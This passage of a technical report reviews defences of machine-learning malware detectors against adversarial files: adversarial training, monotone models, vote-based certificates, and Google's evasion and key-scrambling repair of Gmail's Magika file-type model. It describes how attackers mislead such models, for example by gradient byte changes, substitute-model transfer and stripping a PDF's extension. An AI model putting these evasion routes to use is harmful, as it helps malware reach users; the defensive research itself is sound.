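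Jurečková and colleagues tested the final models only against MAB-Malware, the tool already used in the retraining loop. They ran it on new files, which is a fair test of whether the protection extends to those files, but the tool still had the same set of possible changes. Their claim of "near-total immunity" is therefore too broad. They also say that the process reached an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side can gain much by changing its strategy, but that could be true only for an attacker restricted to this tool. The results for raw-byte models suggest that a different kind of change could work much better.

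### CrowdStrike's adversarial pipeline

At least one large vendor says it uses adversarial training. CrowdStrike's *Leveraging the Dark Side* (2023) describes an automated system that alters known malware, for example by adding text or harmless code, and can produce millions of different files. The company says the files still run and that it trains its models on them.

CrowdStrike reports that this gave "an increase of 19% in retention of malware samples at high confidence levels", which seems to mean that the retrained model remained highly confident about more of the altered malware. This isn't the same as a 19-point rise in the detection rate. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether the increase is relative or in percentage points, and gives neither the starting share nor the number of files. If the original model had remained highly confident about half the files, a relative increase of 19%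 would bring the share to 59.5%, while an increase of 19 points would bring it to 69%.

CrowdStrike reports that, in a separate experiment, adding more adversarial malware to the training data raised the detection rate from 80% to 90% at a fixed false positive rate, on a selection of files meant to resemble those in real use. That would halve the number of missed files. But the company doesn't give the false positive rate, or say whether the test included kinds of change that the training had left out. Its account is therefore only weak evidence about how well the models resist new attacks, though it is good evidence that a vendor considers the method worth using.

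### What a defender may claim

A defender can report which attacks failed and under what conditions. For the best raw-byte model of Lucas and colleagues, a suitable statement would be:

We tested the model on 100 malicious files with three white-box attacks, each of which could add at most 5% to a file's size. The most successful attack got 17% of the files past the model, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. We used the same files to choose the model, and we have not tested attacks that change files in other ways.

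Claims that a model is "robust" or "hardened" need the same details. A defender who has tested a model only against the attack used in retraining can say that it detects more malware altered by that attack than it did before, and give both rates, but cannot say that it resists adversarial malware in general.

If no attack succeeds, the defender should report the number of attempts as well as the percentage. As a rough rule, if n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. The defender would therefore need about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures, to support a claim that an attack succeeds less than 0.1% of the time, and the claim would apply only to that attack on similar files.

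Evaluations should report results for changes left out of training separately, because an average can hide a serious weakness. Against the raw-byte model trained on replaced instructions, the three attacks in the table succeeded 63% of the time on average, but appending content succeeded 94% of the time.

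## Models built to withstand a defined set of changes

Adversarial training makes the tested attacks less likely to succeed, but it can't rule out an attack that nobody has tried. A developer can instead restrict how the model computes its score, so that certain changes to a file can never turn a malicious verdict into a harmless one. Monotone models give this guarantee for any amount of added content. Voting methods known as smoothing give it for a wider range of changes, but only up to a limited size. Both guarantees follow from the model's arithmetic, so they hold even against a white-box attacker.

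### Monotone models

In a monotone model, if file B has every feature of file A and possibly more, B's malice score is at least as high as A's. In symbols, x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′), where f is the model, x and x′ are the features of A and B, and x ≤ x′ means that every feature is at least as large in x′ as in x.

Suppose a detector measures only two features. The number of suspicious operating-system functions that a program requests is a, and the number of text fragments typical of harmless software is b. Two models each flag a program that scores 5 or more:

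- the ordinary model computes 3a − b;
- the monotone model computes 3a.

A malicious program with a = 3 and b = 0 scores 9 under both rules. If the attacker adds five harmless fragments, the ordinary score falls to 4 and the program evades detection. The monotone score stays at 9 however many harmless fragments the attacker adds.

However, the negative weight also prevented some false alarms. A legitimate backup program might request two suspicious functions and contain six harmless fragments. It scores 0 in the ordinary model but 6 in the monotone one, which raises a false alarm. Raising the monotone model's threshold to 7 would fix this, but the model would then miss malware with a = 2 and b = 0, which the ordinary model catches. A monotone model can't use evidence that a file is harmless, so it either raises more false alarms or misses more malware.

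Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed monotone models for Windows malware in 2018. According to *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), the restriction cut their classifier's detection rate over time by 13%. The same paper proposes narrower guarantees for PDF files, whose contents form a tree. For example, a guarantee might cover insertions in only some of the tree's main branches. Covering more changes can make malicious files harder for the model to distinguish from harmless ones, which affects the false positive rate.

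*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018) also applies monotone models to dynamic analysis, using the log of a running program's actions. Each new line in the log can raise the probability that the program is malicious but never lower it, so a product can block the program as soon as the probability crosses the threshold.

### Monotone models in Microsoft Defender

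Microsoft first deployed monotone models in late 2018, in the cloud part of its Defender antivirus. They used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum like the ones above into a probability. Microsoft chose monotone models because attackers routinely add harmless features to malware. One common addition is a digital signature, which criminals can obtain by posing as a legitimate business. The LockerGoga ransomware of 2019 was signed in this way. An ordinary model might let such a file through if its training has linked signatures with harmless files. Adding a signature does not lower the probability of malware that a monotone model calculates.

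The monotone models run alongside the ordinary ones, and another model combines their outputs. Microsoft acknowledged that the monotone models detect less malware overall, but valued them for catching malware that the others miss. By 2019 it had three in service, and one of them blocked malware that no other model blocked on an average of 200,000 devices a month.

This is good evidence that monotone models can be useful in a real product. It doesn't show how many of the blocked files were adversarial malware, because ordinary malware can also have harmless-looking features. Microsoft didn't give a false positive rate either.

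Microsoft discussed an attack that matches the one on Cylance and described its monotone models as key to preventing such attacks, but it reported no test of the altered files on Defender. The guarantee applies to each monotone model, but not necessarily to the whole product. Microsoft didn't say whether Defender blocks everything that a monotone model flags. If it does, added text can't undo the block. If the combining model instead weighs the monotone score against the ordinary scores, added text could still lower the total.

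### When added content lowers a feature

A monotone model protects against added content only if the content can't lower any of the model's features. Gimenez and colleagues prove that monotonicity and this condition on the features are together enough. If a permitted change turns program P into P′ without lowering any feature, then φ(P) ≤ φ(P′), where φ(P) is the feature vector of P. A monotone model f then gives f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)), so if P scores above the threshold, P′ does too.

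Many standard features fail this condition because they measure proportions. If 40 of a file's 100 text fragments are suspicious, adding 300 harmless ones reduces the suspicious share from 40% to 10%. A monotone model that gives this share a positive weight will then lower the file's score.

To measure the effect, Gimenez and colleagues trained models on the standard features of the original EMBER collection and on 40 hand-picked features that are hard to reduce without the malware's source code, such as the number of sections and imported functions. They then ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files that each model had detected. Robustness in the table is the share of these files that the model still detected under all eight attacks. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random malicious file above a random harmless one, so 50% is no better than chance.

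| Model | Standard features: AUC | Standard features: robustness | Hand-picked features: AUC | Hand-picked features: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% | 76.2% | 100% |
| Neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotone neural network | 87.4% | 71.5% | 69.0% | 100% |
| Random forest | 96.2% | 81.0% | 94.6% | 98.5% |

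With the standard features, the monotone models were less accurate than the ordinary ones and no more robust. With the hand-picked features, no attack evaded the monotone models, but they were much too inaccurate to use in a product. Gimenez and colleagues preferred the ordinary random forest with hand-picked features. Only three of the 200 files evaded that model, so most of the improvement came from the choice of features.

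The monotone models with hand-picked features still have an advantage not shown in the table, because the proof rules out evasion by any combination of the permitted changes, including ones the researchers didn't try. Without the proof, zero evasions among 200 files would be compatible with a true evasion rate of about 1.5%.

Gimenez and colleagues also prove the converse, that a developer could rewrite any robust detector as a monotone model on suitable features. A simple version of the argument uses the detector's verdict as the only feature, with 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless. If no permitted change can turn a malicious verdict into a harmless one, this feature can't fall from 1 to 0, and a model that just repeats it is monotone. So in principle, requiring a monotone model doesn't rule out any robust detector. But the theorem doesn't show how to find features that are both accurate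 and hard to lower.

### Replaced and hidden features

An attacker can sometimes replace a suspicious function with an equivalent one, which lowers the count of the first by one and raises the count of the second by one. If a monotone model gives these counts weights of 3 and 1, the score drops by 2. Monotonicity only ensures that additions can't lower the score, and this change also removes a function.

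Gimenez and colleagues designed a detector called ERDALT to handle such replacements. It puts a linear layer, which computes weighted sums of the features, in front of a monotone neural network. For example, the layer could learn to add the two counts, since their total doesn't change when one function replaces the other.

To train the layer L, the researchers compare altered programs with the originals and record how each change moves the features. Call these differences δ₁, δ₂ and so on. Training penalises the layer whenever one of them lowers any of its outputs. If it succeeds for every change available to the attacker, no sequence of n changes can lower an output, because the effects add up:

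L(φ(P′)) − L(φ(P)) = L(δ₁) + … + L(δₙ) ≥ 0.

The proof assumes that each change affects every program's features in the same way and that the developer knows all the changes in advance. In practice, ERDALT learned from 1,033 adversarial examples, and the researchers describe it as "empirically robust" rather than certified.

It reached 96.0% robustness with an AUC of 93.0%. Adversarial training of tree models on the same number of examples gave about 95% robustness and a higher AUC of up to 97.6%. A simpler method discarded every feature that any of the recorded changes had lowered, then trained an ordinary random forest on the rest. No attack evaded this model, and its AUC was 95.2%. All the attacks used the same software package, so these results are little guide to how any of the methods would perform against new kinds of change.

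Monotone models offer no guarantee against packing, which hides evidence from the model. They also offer none against an attacker who has the source code and can remove suspicious features altogether.

### Keeping the strongest evidence

In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tried to reduce the drawbacks of monotone models. Their detector, MalSets, classifies Android apps by the text strings that a static tool extracts, such as the permissions an app requests and the functions it calls. Most detectors recognise only a fixed list of strings chosen during training. In this study, a list of 10,000 strings covered a median of just 28% of an app's strings.

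MalSets works in four steps:

1. A general-purpose text model converts each string into 3,072 numbers. This works for strings that never appeared in training.
2. A small neural network reduces these to 200 numbers per string.
3. For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps only the highest value among all the app's strings.
4. A weighted sum of these 200 maximums, with no negative weights, gives the malice score.

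The third step makes the guarantee possible, because adding items to a set can't lower its maximum. If S is the app's original strings, O is the added ones and rⱼ is the highest value at position j, then

rⱼ(S ∪ O) = max(rⱼ(S), rⱼ(O)) ≥ rⱼ(S).

None of the 200 maximums can fall, and because there are no negative weights, the score can't fall either. The small neural network in the second step needs no restriction, because it processes each string separately. MalSets is therefore less constrained in what it can learn than a network whose weights must all be non-negative.

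The restriction has to cover every way added content could lower the score. When Herzog and colleagues restricted only the last layer of an ordinary neural network, the white-box attack still succeeded every time. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) report a similar mistake in a version of MalConv with non-negative weights (*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*). Its developers had trained it with a final step that compares a "malicious" output with a "harmless" one, and non-negative weights don't help in that design because added content can raise the harmless output.

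#### What the guarantee costs

Herzog and colleagues trained their detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from 30 later months, up to December 2024. Each month they labelled the 400 apps that each detector was least sure about and retrained it. They tested five attacks, each of which could add at most 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. None of the attacks evaded MalSets, but the white-box attack succeeded 96.5% of the time against the same design without the restriction on the final weights.

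The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, on unaltered apps.

| Type of detector | Ordinary version | Monotone version | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

MalSets was slightly better than the ordinary neural network and far better than the older monotone models, partly because it receives all of an app's strings. A monotone model can't flag a malicious app without also flagging any harmless app that has all the same features and more. Herzog and colleagues report that 32% of malware has this problem when the detector recognises 10,000 strings, and 3% when it uses every string.

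With no attack, the guarantee still lowered F1 by almost ten points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often attackers alter their malware. In another test, the attacker altered every malicious app, and the altered apps also entered the monthly retraining. The unrestricted version's F1 fell to 36.7, and to 30.3 when the attacker kept making changes until the app was also unlikely to be chosen for labelling. MalSets stayed at 38.4, two to eight points ahead. Deliberate evasion of learned models still seems uncommon, so a vendor would probably do better to run a monotone model alongside its main one, as Microsoft did, than to replace the main one.

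The loss that matters most to a vendor is the drop in detection rate at a fixed, very low false positive rate. Neither these F1 scores nor the AUC figures of Gimenez and colleagues measure it. AUC averages over all false positive rates, including ones too high for any product, and F1 depends on the threshold that each detector uses.

MalSets also has the usual limits of a monotone model. Herzog and colleagues don't let their attacks remove or disguise features, and they describe removing malicious features without breaking the malware as an open problem. They tested MalSets only on Android apps. Detectors for Windows programs measure sets of strings but also header values and byte statistics, which the guarantee wouldn't cover.

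### Certificates from counting votes

Smoothing can protect against replaced bytes as well as added ones. The detector classifies many pieces or altered copies of a file separately and takes the majority verdict, so a small change to the file affects only some of the votes. If the majority is large enough, the detector can issue a robustness certificate stating that no change up to a given size would alter the verdict, though the verdict may still be wrong.

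In the simplest version, the detector cuts the file into chunks of equal size. Suppose M chunks get a malicious vote and H get a harmless one, with ties counting as malicious. The attacker changes k of the original chunks and adds n new ones. In the worst case, all k changed chunks switch from malicious to harmless and all n new chunks vote harmless. The file still gets a malicious verdict if

M − k ≥ H + k + n, or M − H ≥ 2k + n.

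A changed chunk costs two votes because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. An added chunk costs only one.

For example, a 102,400-byte file divided into 200 chunks of 512 bytes might receive 170 malicious votes and 30 harmless ones, a margin of 140. To reverse the verdict, an attacker would need to add more than 140 chunks, or 70% of the file's size, or replace more than 70 existing chunks. Because one continuous block can overlap an extra chunk at its edge, the certificate covers replacement blocks of up to 69 × 512 = 35,328 bytes.

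The formula also puts an upper limit on what this method can guarantee. Even if every original chunk gets a malicious vote, an attacker can outvote them by adding enough harmless-looking content to more than double the file's size.

Gibert and colleagues use this method for raw-byte models, with a slightly more cautious count. Content inserted in the middle of a file would normally push later bytes into different chunks and could change all their votes. The detector prevents this by first padding each section to a whole number of chunks. Their theorem for added content assumes that nothing else in the file changes, but adding a section also alters the header, and the detector could lose two more votes for each altered header chunk.

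#### Voting over thinned copies

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, let the model vote on copies of the file from which the detector has randomly deleted most of the bytes. Suppose each byte has a probability p of deletion and the attacker has replaced r bytes. All r of them disappear from a copy with probability pʳ, and what remains could equally have come from the original file. The attack can therefore change at most a share 1 − pʳ of the votes. If the original file's share of malicious votes is μ, the verdict is safe as long as

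μ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ½.

Huang and colleagues prove that the same bound covers inserted and deleted bytes. With p = 99.5% and a unanimous vote, the condition becomes 0.995ʳ ≥ ½, which holds for up to 138 bytes. The median certificate in their main test covered 137 bytes, close to that maximum. Deleting 99.9% of the bytes raised the median to 688 but reduced clean accuracy from 96.5% to 83.7%. The detector can only sample the possible copies, so these certificates hold with high probability, not certainty.

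#### Certified sizes and real attacks

The table compares results from three studies. The last column shows the share of test files that the detector both classified correctly and certified against the stated change. The row for large windows comes from *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which divided a 2 MB input into eight windows.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Change covered | Correct and certified |
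|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks of 512 bytes | 96.1% | Added content, 10% of file size | 94.9% |
| Chunks of 512 bytes | 96.1% | Added content, 50% of file size | 85.6% |
| Chunks of 512 bytes | 96.1% | Added content, 90% of file size | 43.1% |
| Chunks of 512 bytes | 96.1% | Added content, 100% of file size | 0% |
| Eight windows of 256 KB | 97.8% | One changed block of up to 255 KB | 40.9% |
| Copies with 99.5% of bytes deleted | 96.5% | Any 128 single-byte edits | 91% |

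The studies used different files, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Saha and colleagues also report that using 24 smaller windows raised the certified share to 54.0% but lowered clean accuracy to 90.2%. That certificate covers a block of only about 85 KB, a third of the size covered with eight windows.

A certificate for 128 bytes covers very little of what attackers can change. One standard attack in the tests by Gibert and colleagues inserts up to 4,096 bytes, and a malware author can usually add far more. Huang and colleagues justify the size by comparing it with signatures. They ran a widely used set of detection rules on a sample of files and found that in 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule. Certificates of this size would therefore cover edits that defeat many signatures. The comparison is fair for signatures, but an attacker trying to evade a learned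 model has no reason to stop at 128 bytes.

Certificates based on chunks cover much more. Gibert and colleagues combined several kinds of change into one attack on 500 malicious files. MalConv detected 33.0% of the altered files, while the version that votes over chunks detected 85.2%, and its certificates guaranteed detection of 81.6%. But detection fell sharply when the researchers added at least as much harmless content as the original file contained, as expected from the vote count.

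Smoothing can also protect against changes that its certificates don't cover. Saha and colleagues' certificates cover changes to one continuous block, but the researchers also tested an attack that moves code around throughout the file. The attack succeeded 89.5% of the time against MalConv and between 1% and 42% against the versions with windows.

Very large additions can cancel out these gains. In the benchmark of 30 detectors by Ponte and colleagues, some attacks added megabytes of content. MalConv's robustness score fell from 0.18 out of 1 to 0.11 with fixed chunks and 0.14 with random deletion. The raw-byte network that reads only the first 100 KB fell from 0.79 to 0.58 and 0.61, respectively. Two weaker networks improved with fixed chunks, but neither scored above 0.19. The researchers had prepared the attacks on other models, which should have made them less effective against the smoothed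 ones. These results are probably worse than those of Gibert and colleagues because the benchmark averages over much larger additions, which can leave a file with more harmless chunks than original ones.

Voting can also make it harder to control false alarms. Ponte and colleagues set the other detectors to a false positive rate of 1%, but left the smoothed models at a simple majority because changing the threshold might invalidate their certificates. A vendor could recalculate the certificates for a stricter threshold, but they would cover less. In the earlier example, 170 of 200 chunks voted malicious, and the certificate covered 140 added chunks. If the detector required 70% of the votes to flag a file, those 170 votes would be enough only while the file had at most 242 chunks, so the certificate would cover 42 added chunks, or 21% of the file's original size.

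## How Gmail's file-type model was evaded and repaired

Most of the repairs described so far either were tested only in the laboratory or went into products whose vendors published few measurements. The best-documented repair of a deployed model is the one Google made in 2025 to Magika, a neural network that identifies a file's type, such as PDF, Windows program or JavaScript. Gmail uses Magika's output to help choose which malware scanner examines an attachment, but Magika doesn't itself classify files as malicious or safe.

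Milad Nasr and nine colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind tested the model, Magika, in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. They found that an attacker could make Magika misidentify a file by changing a few of its bytes. They then compared several repairs and helped Gmail's engineers deploy one. Seven of the ten had also worked on Magika.

### What Magika does

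A file's name is not a reliable sign of its type, because anyone can change the name. Older tools identify the type by using hand-written rules to look for characteristic patterns, and an extra space can be enough to mislead them. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that learns the patterns instead. It reads 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of the file and computes a probability for each of 113 types. If no type is probable enough, it returns a generic label such as "text" or "unknown". The developers trained it on 24 million files, and it reached an average F1 score of 99% on a separate test set. It takes about 6 milliseconds per file on one processor.

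Gmail first checks an attachment against signatures. Magika and some older file-type detectors then help select a specialised scanner, because the system handles hundreds of billions of files a week and running every scanner on each one would take too much computation. Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that Magika sends several million files a day to Microsoft Office document scanners that would not otherwise have received them.

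The same arrangement makes Magika's errors dangerous. If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF as a Windows program, the PDF may go to a scanner that isn't designed to recognise PDF malware. The attacker then doesn't have to evade the PDF scanner, which is harder than evading Magika.

Fratantonio and colleagues had warned in 2024 that attackers could use the published model to find small changes to a file that would mislead the model, although keeping the altered file usable might be difficult. Gmail added Magika to its existing detectors because Magika was more accurate on many important file types. For those types, Gmail came to depend on a model that was not designed to resist attack.

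### The attack and its conditions

Google published Magika's parameters in early 2024, and Gmail ran the same version. Nasr and colleagues suspected this and confirmed it by sending files through Gmail and comparing the results. Anyone who downloaded Magika therefore had white-box access to a model used in Gmail and did not need to extract it from a product, as Skylight's researchers had done with Cylance's model.

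The researchers used the model's gradient to search for changes to a file that would alter its classification. At first, they did not require the changed file to still open. Changing five bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of 1,130 files, ten of each type. They then restricted the search to parts of a file that can change without affecting what it does, and tested seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and two Office formats. With 13 changed bytes, the attack succeeded 90% of the time, and with more changes it always succeeded.

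Thirteen bytes is a tiny part of a large file but almost 1% of what Magika reads. A malware author can usually change far more, so the number is a better measure of the model's sensitivity than of the attacker's effort.

The 90% is the share of files that Magika misidentified, not the share of malware that Gmail would deliver. The files came from Magika's own test set, from which Magika's developers had excluded any VirusTotal file that an antivirus engine flagged. The sample was also small, with ten files for each of the seven formats, or about 70 in total. The files in the Gmail demonstration were the only ones in which Nasr and colleagues checked that malware still worked.

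For that demonstration, they obtained permission from the Gmail team and sent one altered malicious PDF to a second account of their own. Gmail delivered it. Several conditions had to hold:

- Popular antivirus scanners did not already detect the PDF, so a signature was unlikely to stop it.
- The altered file also had to mislead older file-type tools that use rules.
- The file had to travel without its usual extension, because Gmail appeared to send anything named as a PDF straight to the PDF scanner.

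The missing extension could also stop the recipient from opening the file. The file opened normally on one version of Ubuntu Linux, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to restore the extension.

The researchers write that Gmail would have detected the malware without the changes made to mislead Magika, but they don't describe testing this by sending the same PDF without those changes. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that a misidentified file could get through, but weaker evidence that the right scanner would have caught this one. Nasr and colleagues report that none of their attacks still works against Gmail.

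### Private models and substitute models

As an obvious first repair, Google could replace the published model in Gmail with a private version, so that an attacker would have to rely on transfer attacks. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows Magika's design, the training code and the type of defence, and who can collect similar files and train substitute models. The attacker lacks only the private model's parameters and any secret settings.

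The researchers first retrained Magika with different random starting values. Attacks prepared on one such model succeeded against another 35% of the time when ten bytes were changed, compared with about 90% for a direct attack. But an attacker can train several substitutes and look for changes that fool all of them, since these are more likely to exploit a weakness that the private model shares. As the number of substitutes grew, the success rate approached that of a direct attack.

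Giving the private model a different architecture made attacks even less likely to transfer to it when the attacker had only one substitute model. As before, training a varied set of substitutes made the attack more successful but could not guarantee evasion.

#### Hiding which bytes the model reads

Google could also keep secret which parts of the file the private model reads. The researchers moved each of the three samples by up to a few hundred bytes and kept the total at 1,536 bytes. An attack on a single substitute model then transferred to the private model much less often, since some of the changed bytes might be outside the parts it reads.

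An attacker can respond by training substitutes with many different choices of bytes. Nasr and colleagues trained up to 4,096 substitutes and achieved a success rate above 90%. They also found that an attacker who sent test files to the target could narrow down its hidden choice of bytes and needed fewer substitutes as a result.

This defence did make attacks require more computing. Fratantonio and colleagues took six days and 21 hours to train the original Magika on a computer with one graphics processor. At that rate, an attacker would need about 77 years to train 4,096 models on the same computer. Training substitutes would probably take far less time, because the original was already very accurate after its first few passes through the training data and a substitute doesn't have to be as good. The computing might still be too expensive for a criminal group, but a government could afford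 it.

#### Adversarial training

The researchers also used adversarial training to produce three private models, one each for training files altered by up to 5, 10 and 15 bytes. The training made each model better at resisting small changes, but attacks succeeded almost every time once they went a little beyond the limit used in training.

Adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean files from 99% to 97% at a limit of 10 bytes, and to below 90% at 15. Gmail could hardly accept this, because even a loss of two percentage points would mean two billion more errors for every 100 billion files if it carried over to real attachments. The actual number could be quite different, since the test set contained equal numbers of each file type, unlike Gmail's traffic.

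The researchers also tested only a limited version of adversarial training. They created the altered files by attacking the public model, which stayed fixed, whereas full adversarial training keeps attacking the model as it learns. The result is a good reason not to use this version in Gmail, but it doesn't rule out other forms of adversarial training for Magika.

#### Making the two models' gradients differ

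A transfer attack is more likely to work when two models respond to small changes in their input in similar ways. In *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) studied transfer attacks against companies that put a small model on customers' devices and keep a larger one on their servers, as many antivirus vendors do. They tested 19 pairs of image classifiers and found that an attacker who had the small model needed 10 to 100 times fewer queries to fool the large one.

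Their repair, called similarity unpairing, trains the public model to respond differently from the private one. In the version for Magika, training minimises

classification error + λ × similarity of the two models' gradients.

The similarity is the cosine measure described earlier, and λ sets its weight. The first term keeps the public model accurate, while the second penalizes weak directions it shares with the private model. Hong and colleagues reported that this reduced transfer by 50 to 80% in their image tests.

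Unpairing had little effect on the accuracy of Magika's public model and made that model less useful to an attacker with no other substitute. But an attacker who knew the method could train more unpaired models and attack them together, which again reduced the number of bytes needed for evasion. Unpairing also has to come before publication. Google had already published the model that Gmail was using, and changing the public version could not remove the copies people had downloaded.

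### The secret key

The repair Google deployed scrambles Magika's 1,536 input bytes with a secret key before the model processes them. The scrambling uses part of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher that works on 16-byte blocks, so the input forms 96 blocks.

NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* specifies 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on the length of the key. A typical round has four steps:

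1. It replaces each byte with another one from a fixed table.
2. It rearranges the bytes within the block.
3. It mixes them in groups of four.
4. It combines the result with a value derived from the key.

AES also combines the block with key material before the first round. Gmail's version of Magika uses a single round. If that round includes the mixing step, which AES leaves out of its last round, changing one input byte changes four of the 16 scrambled bytes. A second round would spread the change to the whole block.

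Google trains the private model on files scrambled with the same key, so the model learns what each file type looks like after scrambling. It can do this because the same key scrambles every block separately. If two files have the same 16 bytes at the start of a block, their scrambled blocks also match, so a typical PDF opening becomes a different but equally regular pattern. More rounds of scrambling reduced accuracy significantly, probably because files that differed by only a byte or two no longer looked alike. Linking each block to the previous one also seriously reduced accuracy.

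An attacker doesn't know Google's key and has to train substitute models with other keys. A change to a file that produces misleading values under one key produces unrelated values under another. The earlier defence hid which bytes the model read, but there were so few possibilities that the attacker could cover them with substitutes. Even the shortest AES key, at 128 bits, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values.

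Nasr and colleagues tested the defence with 512 substitute models, each with its own key. Changes that fooled all 512 succeeded against the protected model only 20% of the time, even with 50 changed bytes. Some of those successes may not be due to transfer, since changing enough bytes at random also causes errors. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, which is negligible because the model takes several milliseconds.

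This 20% is more fairly compared with the results for the other private models than with the 90% for 13 bytes, which came from an attacker who had the exact model. Part of the improvement over that 90% comes from running a private model. Many substitutes could defeat the other private models, but the keyed model largely withstood such attacks.

The test may understate how well attacks can transfer. The attack depends on gradients, but the cipher's table replaces bytes abruptly and gives no useful gradient. Nasr and colleagues don't explain how their search dealt with this, so an attack designed for scrambled inputs might do better. They also measured only how often Magika misidentified files, and don't report whether the amount of malware Gmail blocks changed.

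### What the secrecy protects

The defence follows the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key becomes public. Google has published the code for its defence. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) applied the rule to defences for neural networks and proposed changing the key after an attack. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposed putting a secret transformation in front of a classifier.

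A secret key does not give Magika the security of full AES, because one round of AES is very weak encryption. In *Low Data Complexity Attacks on AES*, Bouillaguet, Derbez and colleagues found that an attacker with two blocks and their scrambled versions can recover the key of one-round AES with about 4,000 trial encryptions, which takes very little computation. Gmail's key is safe from this attack only as long as the scrambled bytes stay on Google's servers. An attacker who obtained the key and the model would have white-box access again, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that such an attack could succeed.

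If the key leaked, Google could change it, but would also have to retrain the model. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes the same requirement for a similar defence of image classifiers. Retraining a model as small as Magika takes days, which seems practical. Retraining an antivirus model on hundreds of millions of files would be a much larger job, and the new model would have to be checked again for false alarms.

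Secrecy also can't stop an attacker from learning through queries. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) studied malware detectors that regularly change their configuration to confuse attackers. Both transfer and query attacks still achieved high evasion rates on Android and Windows, and the researchers could work out important hidden settings from the detectors' behaviour. Attacks designed for an earlier keyed defence for image classifiers could also bypass it, according to *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023).

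Nasr and colleagues found that attacking the protected Magika model directly worked better than transferring attacks to it, and they warn that a search with a large query budget could succeed. In Gmail, an attacker would have to send many attachments and see which ones arrive. But Google can limit or close the accounts involved, and a delivered message reveals little about which component made the error.

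A secret key gives much less protection to an antivirus model that runs on the attacker's own computer than to one in the cloud, because the attacker can query the local model without limit and may be able to extract it along with the key.

Antivirus signatures have a similar problem. Even if a vendor keeps them confidential, an attacker can alter a detected file repeatedly and infer from the verdicts which parts the signatures match. *Signature Knowledge Shielding* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds decoy signatures that also flag the file, which makes the verdicts harder to interpret. In tests on ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, the best version raised the average number of queries an attacker needed by up to 282 times.

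The decoys also flagged an additional 0.0891% of harmless files, or about nine in 10,000. Bošanský and colleagues put the total a product can tolerate at about one in 10,000. Making evasion harder can therefore also burden customers with false alarms. The key in Gmail has less of a downside by comparison, although Nasr and colleagues describe its effect on accuracy only in general terms.

### Raising the attacker's cost

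Nasr and colleagues aimed to make Magika difficult enough to attack that it would no longer be the weakest part of Gmail's defences, rather than impossible to evade. Apruzzese and colleagues argue similarly that attackers choose the easiest method that works. The aim is sensible for a component that only selects a scanner, and it let Google deploy a partial repair instead of waiting for a complete one.

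It is hard to tell whether Google achieved that aim, because the researchers didn't measure how difficult the rest of Gmail is to evade. They counted changed bytes, which they admit is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. The number of substitute models is a better one. If each of the 512 took as long to train as the original Magika, training them all would take about 3,500 days on one graphics processor, and the attack would still succeed only 20% of the time. That would deter most criminals, unless they had an easier way to query the real system.

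The method may not work as well for models that judge whether files are malicious. Nasr and colleagues suspect that Magika works despite the scrambling because file types differ so much. Malware and harmless programs often share the same format and much of the same content, so scrambling could destroy the small differences between them. The researchers leave this for future work.

### Whether to publish the model

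The attack is a strong argument against publishing a model that a security system uses. Publication gave attackers an exact copy of one of Gmail's components, and Hong and colleagues' results suggest that even a similar model can save attackers a lot of work.

The main argument for publishing a model is that other people can use it and look for its faults. Magika's developers had invited researchers to send them adversarial examples. This case is only modest evidence of that benefit, since Google's own staff carried out the attack and could have attacked an unpublished model. But publication also let outsiders study a real component instead of a laboratory imitation. Nasr and colleagues published their results and the defence code, but withheld the attack code so that criminals couldn't use it in malware campaigns.

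A company could avoid the conflict by training the public and private models separately, on different data and with different designs. Hong and colleagues point out that the public model would then give attackers nothing they couldn't have built themselves. But the company would have to maintain two training systems, and the public model would probably be less accurate. Google's key is a compromise that takes less work. Nasr and colleagues argue that the public model now gives an attacker no advantage against the private one, though their tests support this only for the transfer attacks they tried.

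Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (6 November 2025) reports that Magika is downloaded more than a million times a month and supports over 200 file types. According to Google's *Magika* project page, the model still helps route files in Gmail, Google Drive and Safe Browsing, which warns people about dangerous websites and downloads.

The key protects Gmail's private model, but the parameters of the downloadable Magika model are public. The announcement of version 1.0 describes improvements in speed, accuracy and range, but does not mention a defence against adversarial files. VirusTotal and the malware-tracking project abuse.ch also use Magika. An organisation that relies on the public version to decide which files to scan would need to train a private model with its own key to get the same protection. The defence code is available, but Google's training data is not.

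## Whether the other layers of a detector make up for a weak model

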